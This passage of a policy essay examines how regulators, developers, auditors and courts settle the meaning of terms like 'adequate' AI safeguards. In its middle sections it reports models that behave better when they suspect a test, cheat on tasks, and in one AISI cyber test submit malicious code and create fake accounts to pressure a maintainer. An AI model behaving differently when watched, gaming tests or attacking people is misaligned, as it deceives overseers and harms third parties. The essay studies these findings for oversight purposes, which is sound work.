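This difficulty does not defeat the proposal, because ignorance makes detailed rules worse too. If a regulator ordered every developer to use a particular filter, everyone would know what to do, but the filter might not work. American nuclear regulators did begin with concrete rules and move towards principles later. Schuett and colleagues accept that a similar approach might suit AI if policymakers could already describe adequate safety measures, people outside the companies could develop them equally well, and legal certainty were a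 major aim.

### What researchers can't yet measure

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, reviews evidence published before December 2025. It describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use. In one study, models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests stayed about the same.

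Bengio and colleagues also found too little evidence on how to measure the severity of emerging risks and how well safeguards work outside the laboratory. Engineers in older safety-critical industries often have to show that a system meets a numerical reliability target, but computer scientists can't yet give comparable assurances that an AI model will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

These gaps limit which interpretations of a principle anyone can use. An enforcer could interpret "adequate" to mean that a safeguard fails less than once in a million attempts, and developers could understand that. But if nobody can measure failure rates that low against inventive attackers, no developer could prove that it complied.

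Bengio and colleagues also point out that there is no established way to validate a developer's pre-release decision that a risk is acceptable. Better measurement would not solve this, because someone would still have to choose a standard and decide who applies it.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluators face a newer problem when a model suspects it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases.

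That figure does not show that suspicion made the model behave better. Anthropic's own audits used a narrower measure, the share of conversations in which awareness of a test shaped a real choice. This share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, higher than the 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic barely estimated the size of the effect or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

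A small experiment on a related model suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it sometimes cheated, then added a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one task and one added sentence.

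Suppose, for illustration, that a model cheats 7% of the time when it suspects a test and 34% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluation runs, evaluators will see it cheat in about 8% of them:

0.96 × 7% + 0.04 × 34% ≈ 8%

If it suspects a test in only 10% of ordinary uses, it will cheat in about 31% of those:

0.10 × 7% + 0.90 × 34% ≈ 31%

Evaluators could count only the runs in which the model showed no suspicion, but that would leave about 40 of every 1,000. If none of those 40 showed a failure, evaluators could be 95% confident only that the failure rate was below about 7%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 runs without a failure. The 40 might also be unusual cases.

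A dispute between AISI and Anthropic stems from a similar problem. In July 2026, AISI found that models had acted against real people during its cybersecurity tests. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

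AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were more aware of being evaluated. This is a dispute about fact, but more tests of the same kind may not settle it, because a well-trained model and one that is aware of being tested can behave identically. Researchers would need to vary the model's awareness of being evaluated and see whether its behaviour changes too.

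### How far apart the experts are

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Depending on how they worded the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, and the median answer was 5% or 10%. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so researchers might answer differently now.

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people to find out why people disagree so much about AI risk. The participants were mostly AI experts worried about catastrophe and skilled general forecasters who were not. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

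After weeks of discussion, neither group had moved much towards the other's view. They also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change their minds, but they expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. Their estimates of the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% and 30%, so part of their disagreement was about timing.

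This result complicates the test of giving both sides the same evidence. The participants disagreed about a fact, the probability of a catastrophe, but they interpreted the same arguments through different beliefs about how quickly the world changes. More evidence might eventually settle a dispute like theirs, but perhaps not before a regulator has to act. An enforcer can often decide whether a filter works without knowing the chance of human extinction, though that chance matters more in deciding how good the filter should be.

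### Acting too early or too late

Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may commit itself to measures that don't work or do harm, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious danger.

Laws that define frontier models by the computing power used to train them show the danger of acting early. Developers have since found ways to improve models by giving them more computing power when they answer, so a model could fall below the legal threshold and still be very capable.

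How long to wait depends partly on value. Suppose a new rule would waste $1 billion if a danger turns out not to exist, and a year's delay would cause $10 billion of harm if the danger is real. If *p* is the chance that it is real, acting now has the lower expected cost when

*p* × 10 > (1 − *p*) × 1

or when *p* is above about 9%. An official who thinks the harm should count double would act at about 5%. The two officials could agree on all the evidence and still act at different times.

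Waiting also helps only if the evidence improves in the meantime. Drug regulators can usually expect to know more about a medicine each year, because patients keep taking the same chemical. AI developers replace their models within months, so regulators may learn little about this year's model from last year's results. AISI also reports that several properties that make AI systems easier to monitor are weakening. If that continues, a government that waits may have worse evidence about the newest models than it now has about today's.

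*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by 13 writers, presents California's SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma. Developers disclose evidence, which can inform later policy once the state has tried to verify it. The state therefore acts early, but mainly to collect information.

### Agreeing on procedure first

The same idea could apply to the meaning of broad terms. Developers, evaluators and enforcers would first agree on what counts as evidence, who checks it and when testing can stop. They would wait until they know more to decide how safe a model must be.

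The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein provided an argument for this approach in the 1990s with his idea of "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. People can support a law protecting endangered species because they feel a duty to other species, want to preserve ecosystems, or think a rare plant might yield a medicine. In the 1980s, members of the US Sentencing Commission disagreed about whether punishment should mainly give offenders what they deserve or prevent crime, so they based much of their guidelines on the sentences judges had typically given.

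A developer who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely and a critic who fears one could both support a month of outside testing before each release. The developer expects the tests to show the model is safe, and the critic expects them to reveal dangers.

They might also agree on how to treat a model that suspects a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran AISI's July evaluation in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

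The two sides can agree on a rule like this more easily before a test, when neither knows whom it will help. Medicine offers some evidence that this timing matters. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. They found that 57% of the trials published before 2000, when researchers did not have to register their main outcome in advance, reported a benefit, compared with 8% of later trials. Other things changed over the same period, but researchers who choose their measure after seeing the data can often find one that looks good.

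Agreement about who checks the evidence could also prevent arguments over trust. METR's reviewers examined part of Anthropic's August risk assessment using only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that Anthropic made no redactions and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. If the evaluator had a right to publish, readers would have less reason to worry that a harsher review would be blocked.

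Outside scrutiny can improve a company's own checks too. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that while preparing material for METR, staff found transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. With an agreed stopping rule, it would have known from the start how widely to search.

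### What an agreed procedure can hide

People may accept a procedure only because each expects it to prove them right. Suppose a developer and a state official agree that an outside team will make 1,000 attempts to get past a filter, and 12 succeed. The developer calls the filter adequate, and the official disagrees. They agree about the facts but still disagree about which outcomes are acceptable, a question they had put off. By now the developer has a finished model and customers waiting for it, so the official will find it harder to insist on a better filter.

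Sunstein's examples don't quite support putting procedure first. Supporters of the endangered-species law agree that the government should protect the animals but disagree about why, whereas the developer and the official agree on how to test the filter but not on what should happen next. Sunstein did recognise agreements like theirs, in which people accept a general principle but disagree about particular cases, and "adequate safeguards" is a good example. But his main argument favours agreement on particular decisions, which here would mean agreeing on whether to release a given model.

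Procedural choices also affect the result. If evaluators exclude every run in which a model suspects a test, they may overlook most of its bad behaviour. If they count every such run in full, they may blame the model for attacking people it believed were simulated. The choice of baseline, such as a world with or without rival models, can determine whether a risk looks serious. A developer and a critic who understood these effects would probably argue about the procedure almost as much as about the verdict.

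A developer might also treat the procedure as its whole duty. It could tell a court that it ran every agreed test, and a judge with no other standard might accept that as proof of adequacy. The people who postponed the harder question may also never return to it. Congress took 40 years to revisit "unreasonable risk" in the Toxic Substances Control Act, and even then did not define it.

Procedure is therefore most useful for disputes about fact. To expose other disagreements, the developer and the official could each write down, before the test, how many successful attacks would make the filter inadequate. If the developer wrote 20 and the official wrote 5, they would know in advance that they would agree about a result of 2 or 50 but disagree about 12.

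They could then ask why their numbers differ while there is still time to improve the filter. If the official expects more people to attack the model, evidence about attackers might narrow the gap. If the official thinks the public should face less risk, more testing won't help, and someone with the authority to set the standard will have to choose.

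## How shared readings are built and who controls them

Regulators and firms usually come to read a broad legal term the same way through some mix of repeated talks, official guidance, industry codes, shared auditors and published decisions. Each has worked in some other field, though often slowly and never perfectly. For frontier AI, codes and technical papers are furthest along, and developers wrote or helped write many of them. Developers therefore have more influence than anyone else over what a word like "adequate" comes to mean.

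All five means also need officials who know enough to argue with a developer, and governments are still hiring them.

### Talking to firms one at a time

In Black's account of regulatory conversations, a firm has to think through what a principle requires in its own case, and the regulator has to give clear guidance. Suppose a bank that must treat customers fairly plans to put the warning about a risky savings product on page nine of a brochure. Its supervisor objects that few customers read that far, and the bank moves the warning to the front. Both now take "fairly" to require putting such a warning where customers will read it, though the rulebook doesn't say so. After enough of these exchanges, the bank can guess what the supervisor will say about its next product.

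The Financial Services Authority (FSA) did this on a large scale for its fairness principle. Its staff followed products from design to sale and beyond, and made firms show at each stage that they had put the customer's interests at the centre. Black considers this much more intrusive than ordinary inspection. Firms and officials still argued over who should work out what the principle required. Firms wanted more specific guidance, while officials thought this was the firms' job and did not want to become "unpaid consultants".

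An understanding reached in a private meeting doesn't help a rival firm that wasn't there. People also speak less freely if an official may later quote them in court. Black thinks principles-based regulation needs a culture of restraint in litigation, especially in the United States. Lawyers for a California developer would probably advise it not to ask the attorney general whether its borderline safeguards are adequate.

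SB 53 creates some regular contact between developers and the state. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 53* (2025), large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. But the attorney general enforces the act, so the office's staff could gradually learn what each developer means by its terms while the lawyers who enforce the act might know none of it.

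The EU's arrangement is closer to the one Black describes, because the AI Office both talks to providers and supervises them. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission encouraged providers to cooperate informally with the office while still training their models.

### From a mine collapse to official guidance

It took about fifty years before employers could look up what "reasonably practicable" meant in British safety law. The law required mine owners to keep underground roads secure unless this was not reasonably practicable. When the side of one road collapsed and killed a miner named Edwards, his widow sued.

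The Court of Appeal ruled for the plaintiff in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). Lord Justice Asquith explained that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble a precaution would take. The owner may leave the precaution out only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk, and must make the comparison before any accident happens.

This is stricter than the formula Judge Hand devised for American negligence cases. If a precaution would prevent £1 million of expected harm, Hand's formula requires it only when it costs less than £1 million. Under *Edwards*, an owner might have to spend £2 million or £3 million on it.

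Parliament used the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" to define employers' main duties in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, and required an employer on trial to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) then supplied the detail. Its guidance on costs and benefits says that an employer might have to spend up to three times the value of the benefit to protect workers, and up to ten times where members of the public face a high risk. HSE does not treat these multiples as fixed, and had suggested them to an inquiry into a nuclear power station in the 1980s.

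For ordinary hazards, HSE tells employers to follow recognised good practice, such as fitting a standard guard to a saw, instead of doing calculations. HSE also decides which practices qualify, so a practice does not count merely because a whole industry follows it. Its approved codes also have legal force. An employer on trial that has ignored a relevant code must show that it met its duty in some other way.

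The European Commission challenged Britain's use of the phrase in court, arguing that it gave employers a defence that European law did not allow. The EU's Court of Justice rejected the case in 2007.

AI developers have no comparable guidance on safeguards. New York's AI office has the power to write some, but it is only starting to hire. California's emergency office has the much narrower power to designate federal laws and guidance documents that meet certain conditions. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines mostly explain which companies and models the EU's rules cover, and contain little about how much risk is acceptable.

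California will also have to decide how much detail it expects in a safety framework. The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and others, lists this among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk "for years to come". The report also recommends that California strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

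The report's approach relies on the state checking companies' claims, which officials can do only if the claims are specific. If a developer promises only "robust" safeguards, officials have nothing to verify. But a developer that lists every test in its framework might have to republish the framework each month.

One compromise would be to require detail on the points where companies' readings differ most, such as which baseline they use, what evidence they need and who makes the final decision. Developers could put the tests in a separate document that is easier to update. An official could then compare five frameworks to see how each company had read the same phrase.

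### Codes that industries write

A regulator with little time or technical knowledge can let an industry write the guidance, then decide whether to endorse it. The FSA cut its money-laundering rules to two pages and relied on guidance from the Joint Money Laundering Steering Group, a committee of financial trade associations. Black points out that the cut was easy because the FSA's rules had mostly repeated that guidance or the legislation.

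Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a court deciding whether a bank employee should have reported a suspicious customer must consider whether the employee followed the committee's guidance, if the Treasury has approved it.

The FSA then extended the idea to its broad principles by "confirming" industry guidance. It called this guidance a "shield" that firms could use in their defence, not a "sword" that the FSA could use against them, though it was not a formal safe harbour. HSE's approved codes are different, because failing to follow one can count against an employer.

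Protection of this kind gives a trade association a reason to write lenient guidance, which protects all its members without restricting any of them. The FSA's main safeguard was its power to refuse to confirm weak guidance. It could also bring together firms with opposing interests, as it did on soft commissions, where brokers rewarded fund managers with extras such as research. There it required representatives of different parts of the industry to agree on guidance.

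SB 53 gives industry codes a role but does not specify who should write them. A developer must describe in its framework how it "approaches" incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The act does not assign anyone to decide when a consensus exists. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the bill does not prescribe particular standards for what developers disclose.

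A developer could do what most of its rivals do, call that the consensus, and still fall well short of best practice. Under Stelling and colleagues' grades, a company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored about three times the median.

The most likely source of an industry consensus is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta later joined. In 2025 it published technical reports on setting thresholds, assessing models and choosing safeguards. These should help companies use the same terms, but they mostly describe a range of practices and leave each company to decide how much risk to accept. If nothing better exists, a developer could cite them in court as evidence of what the industry considers adequate.

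Companies had less control over the EU's Code of Practice, because independent experts led the drafting. About a thousand people and organisations took part, including academics and campaigners. Model providers had their own workshops with the drafters, and the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that these workshops gave the providers privileged access.

Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did in 2025, has to show compliance some other way. The Code's drafters therefore have a great deal of influence over how companies read the Act, although the Court of Justice has the final say on what it means.

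### Auditors who see more than one company

An auditor that visits several companies can carry an interpretation from one to the next. An auditor that examines three developers, for example, will probably notice if one of them uses "continuous monitoring" to mean something much weaker than the others do. When only a few auditors do this work, companies' readings should converge faster, but an auditor's mistake also spreads to every company it visits.

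What auditors agree on may depend on who pays them. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and another $27 million for other services, and it approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt.

In a two-year experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy at 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own pollution auditor, and auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figure was higher. Their reports would have looked consistent to anyone who didn't measure the emissions independently. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other technicians recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to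 pass a plant falsely, and the plants cut their pollution.

Nobody has carried out an audit under Illinois's law because the audit requirement doesn't begin until 2028. An earlier version of California's SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

The state returned to the idea in September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. According to California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), one sets criteria for independent verification organisations, which will review models for safety risks and recommend remedies. The other creates a register of AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that from January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may assess the internal controls a company needs to comply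 with state law. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared California would create a separate system while national and international standards were still developing.

An audit law needs a standard for the audit. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reported that Newsom had asked a group of experts whether California should define an adequate AI audit. The state was therefore trying to interpret "adequate" in a second setting.

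The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the state's recommendations on November 18. Under these recommendations, the state would set baseline standards instead of the companies, and independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. SB 53 would then leave less of the interpretation to developers. But these are proposals, and someone would still have to write the standards.

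*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed private auditing system. Auditors would verify a company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. They could define their own measures rather than accept the company's.

Each audit would also have one of four assurance levels. At the lower levels, auditors would rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest level, which is not yet feasible, they could rule out significant deception by the company. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that Congress created after Enron's collapse, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards.

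*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that several private bodies compete under government supervision. A developer that chose to join one and met that body's "heightened standard of care" would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models.

Competition might produce better ways of checking safety, which is valuable while nobody knows the best method. It would also produce several readings of the same standard, and developers would be tempted to choose the most lenient. Ball proposes safeguards against this, while Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that stop companies from choosing auditors for their leniency. Congress may have to choose between these approaches, because two draft federal bills feature independent verification organisations, according to Third Way's *Check Before Launch*.

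### What the FTC learned about "reasonable" security

A published decision gives people outside the case an example to argue from. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) worked out much of the meaning of "reasonable" data security this way. The statute it enforces bans "unfair or deceptive" practices but does not mention data security. From the early 2000s, the FTC brought more than 50 cases against companies over failures to protect people's data. Nearly all the companies settled, and the FTC published its complaints and the settlements.

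In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), the law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued that lawyers studied the FTC's privacy settlements much as they study court rulings. If the FTC had pursued three companies for storing passwords as plain text, the next company's lawyer knew to advise against it.

The first big court test of the FTC's reading also went in the agency's favor. Hackers had broken into the hotel group Wyndham's systems three times, and Wyndham argued that it had no fair notice of what security the law required. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2015.

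The case against LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory, was harder. An employee had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, and the software exposed a file with details of about 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme.

A different appeals court threw out the order in 2018. The judges assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's carelessness had been unfair. They objected that the order required a complete overhaul but included "precious little about how this is to be accomplished". If the FTC later accused LabMD of disobeying it, a judge would have to work out what the order required.

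The FTC could therefore keep its idea of reasonable security, but it could not simply order a company to have "reasonable" security. It began requiring more specific measures in its orders, such as encryption and yearly staff training. California's attorney general could face a similar problem if he asked a court to order a developer to adopt "adequate" mitigations, although the LabMD decision does not bind California's courts.

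Settlements also give less guidance than they appear to. Companies often settle to avoid the cost of a trial, so no judge rules on the agency's reading of the law. If a complaint lists six security failures, a lawyer can't tell whether having only three of them would have been acceptable.

Frontier developers have even less to study. The disputes of 2026 have produced no ruling on what SB 53 requires, and much of the information that could serve as precedent will stay secret. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that the act exempts incident reports and internal risk assessments from the state's public-records law. From January 2027, the emergency office will report on incidents once a year, but only as anonymised, aggregated information.

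Secrecy is sensible when a report explains how a model got past a security system. Officials could still publish their interpretation without those details, for example by explaining when a developer should have realised that an incident had happened.

### When the industry's reading becomes the law's

Regulators have long understood that whoever interprets a rule has power over the people it binds. Black traces the FSA's principles to a struggle between its predecessor and the self-regulatory bodies beneath it. Those bodies wrote their own rulebooks, and once the predecessor had recognised a body, it could not make that body change a rule. In 1992, after the government amended the law, the predecessor issued ten principles that applied to every firm. The principles were meant both to improve conduct and to establish that the predecessor was in charge.

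The main objection to relying on shared interpretation is that everyone may come to share the industry's reading. The sociologist Lauren Edelman explained how this can happen without bribery or even much lobbying. She called the process "legal endogeneity" because the meaning of the law comes from inside the organisations it is supposed to govern.

Edelman's main example was employment discrimination. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination but left it largely unclear how employers could show that they complied. Employers responded with visible measures such as written policies, grievance procedures and equal-opportunity offices. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these to one another until they became the normal sign of a responsible employer. Judges then began to treat them as evidence that an employer had not discriminated, often without asking whether they worked.

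Edelman and four colleagues tested the theory in *When Organizations Rule* (2011), using a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They looked for three steps: a judge mentioning an employer's compliance measure, treating it as relevant to whether the employer had discriminated, and deferring to it, which meant accepting its existence as evidence of compliance without examining whether it was any good.

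Deference became more common over time. It was most likely when the plaintiff had little clout and when the case depended on features of the employer that a judge could not observe directly.

Judges were bound to mention grievance procedures more often once more employers had them, so the rise in deference is better evidence for the theory than the rise in mentions. The sample also includes only disputes that reached a written opinion, and most disputes settle earlier. Still, the Supreme Court moved in the same direction in 1998, when two of its decisions gave employers a partial defence to harassment claims if they had taken reasonable care to prevent harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the employer's complaints procedure.

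Deference would matter less if the measures reliably worked. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly examined 708 American workplaces and found that diversity training and evaluations of managers did little to increase the share of women and Black employees in management. Making particular people responsible for the results did more. Counting an employer's programmes would therefore not have shown which ones were useful.

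AI developers already have visible safety measures, including published frameworks, safety committees and safety cases. Edelman's findings suggest that judges may rely on these measures because they can't easily observe how seriously a company's staff took a worrying test result. The other condition, a plaintiff with little clout, fits less well because only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and he has far more clout than a typical employee suing over discrimination.

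But SB 53 also starts closer to the outcome Edelman describes than discrimination law did. Congress banned the harmful conduct and judges gradually accepted employers' procedures as evidence of compliance, whereas California's legislature asked mainly for the procedures. A judge who penalises a developer only for departing from its own framework is therefore applying the act as written, however weak the framework may be.

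The people who interpret the new laws also come from a small circle. By the time the Carnegie report came out, one of Ziosi's co-authors had moved to California's Office of Emergency Services and another to Anthropic, while a member of the advisory group, Dean Ball, had joined OpenAI. Ball wrote the proposal for competing private bodies and is also listed as an author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. Its other authors include people from METR, Apollo Research and SaferAI, which could one day do the audits.

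None of this shows that anyone gave biased advice, and California needs officials who understand the technology. People who change jobs bring their interpretations with them, which is one way an interpretive community forms, but they may also bring the same blind spots. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing in either direction. They also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they call for new ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

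### Letting outsiders in

People who don't share a group's assumptions are more likely to question them. Consumer groups and unions helped negotiate the Australian nursing-home standards, and inspectors then asked residents for their opinions. A committee on AI safeguards could include public-health officials, who would have to deal with an epidemic, and companies like Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models attacked in July.

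Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote California's law on verification organisations, has urged countries and AI companies to set up standards committees, according to Johnson. Who sits on them will matter a great deal. The advocacy group ARI wants developers' expertise to inform federal rules but argues that companies that might benefit from weak oversight "cannot write the rules that bind them".

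Outsiders can have a seat without having any influence. A hospital doctor who attends four meetings a year may not be able to follow an argument about how to test a filter, and paying for independent technical advice would help with that. A doctor who studies the subject full-time may start to think like the engineers, so it would also help to replace members regularly.

Published reasons let people object without joining a committee. A finding that safeguards are "adequate" gives critics little to dispute on its own. If the auditor adds that it compared the model with rival models and assumed that attackers would give up after a week, critics can challenge both choices. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors publish redacted reports while company boards, and in some cases regulators, saw the full versions. The redacted reports would need to keep the reasoning even if they left out the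 technical details.

Courts and legislatures can also overrule a reading that an industry has settled on. Judge Hand did this when he refused to let tugboat owners set their own standard of care. Edelman's study suggests that many judges will not, especially when the evidence is hard to see. Legislatures can change the law, but companies influence them too.

SB 53's incident-reporting rules are an example. Legislators made several changes to address opposition, including limiting some categories of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection). *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attack on Hugging Face later fell outside the act's disclosure rules. In August OpenAI, whose models had carried out the attack, asked the state to extend the act to models still in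 training or testing. It also proposed the first draft of a narrow definition of a serious incident, though that definition may well be a good one.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

British factory owners once had a clear shared reading of how much noise was safe. An official code from 1972 set a limit of 90 decibels, averaged over a working day, and employers widely followed it. Some workers exposed to slightly less noise still lost part of their hearing. One of them, Stephanie Baker, who had worked in a knitting factory, sued her employer under a law that required workplaces to be safe "so far as is reasonably practicable".

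The UK Supreme Court ruled against her in 2011, by three votes to two. The majority held that an ordinary employer had been entitled to rely on the code until 1990, when new regulations required employers to act at a lower level, 85 decibels. The code had described 90 decibels as a maximum, not a desirable level.

In the nursing-home study's terms, the factory owners' reading was reliable but much less valid, because it left some workers with damaged hearing. Employers got the certainty that principles-based regulation often lacks, and the judges had a fair reason not to punish them for trusting an official document. But more talks, guidance and audits based on the same number would have made employers more confident in it without protecting anyone's hearing.

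A regulator therefore has to test reliability and validity separately. To test reliability, it could give several AI auditors the same file on an invented model and compare the verdicts they reach before conferring. To test validity, it could plant a serious flaw in the file, such as two safeguards that always fail together. If all the auditors passed the model, their verdicts would be consistent but wrong.

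Planted flaws can test only for mistakes that someone has already thought of. To find other mistakes, a regulator would need evidence from outside the group of auditors, such as surprise rechecks like those in Gujarat and reports of incidents involving models that the auditors had passed. Factory inspectors could eventually compare the noise limit with workers' hearing tests, but an AI regulator can't wait for a catastrophe to find out whether its standard was too low. It would have to learn as much as it could from near misses, most of which it now keeps confidential.
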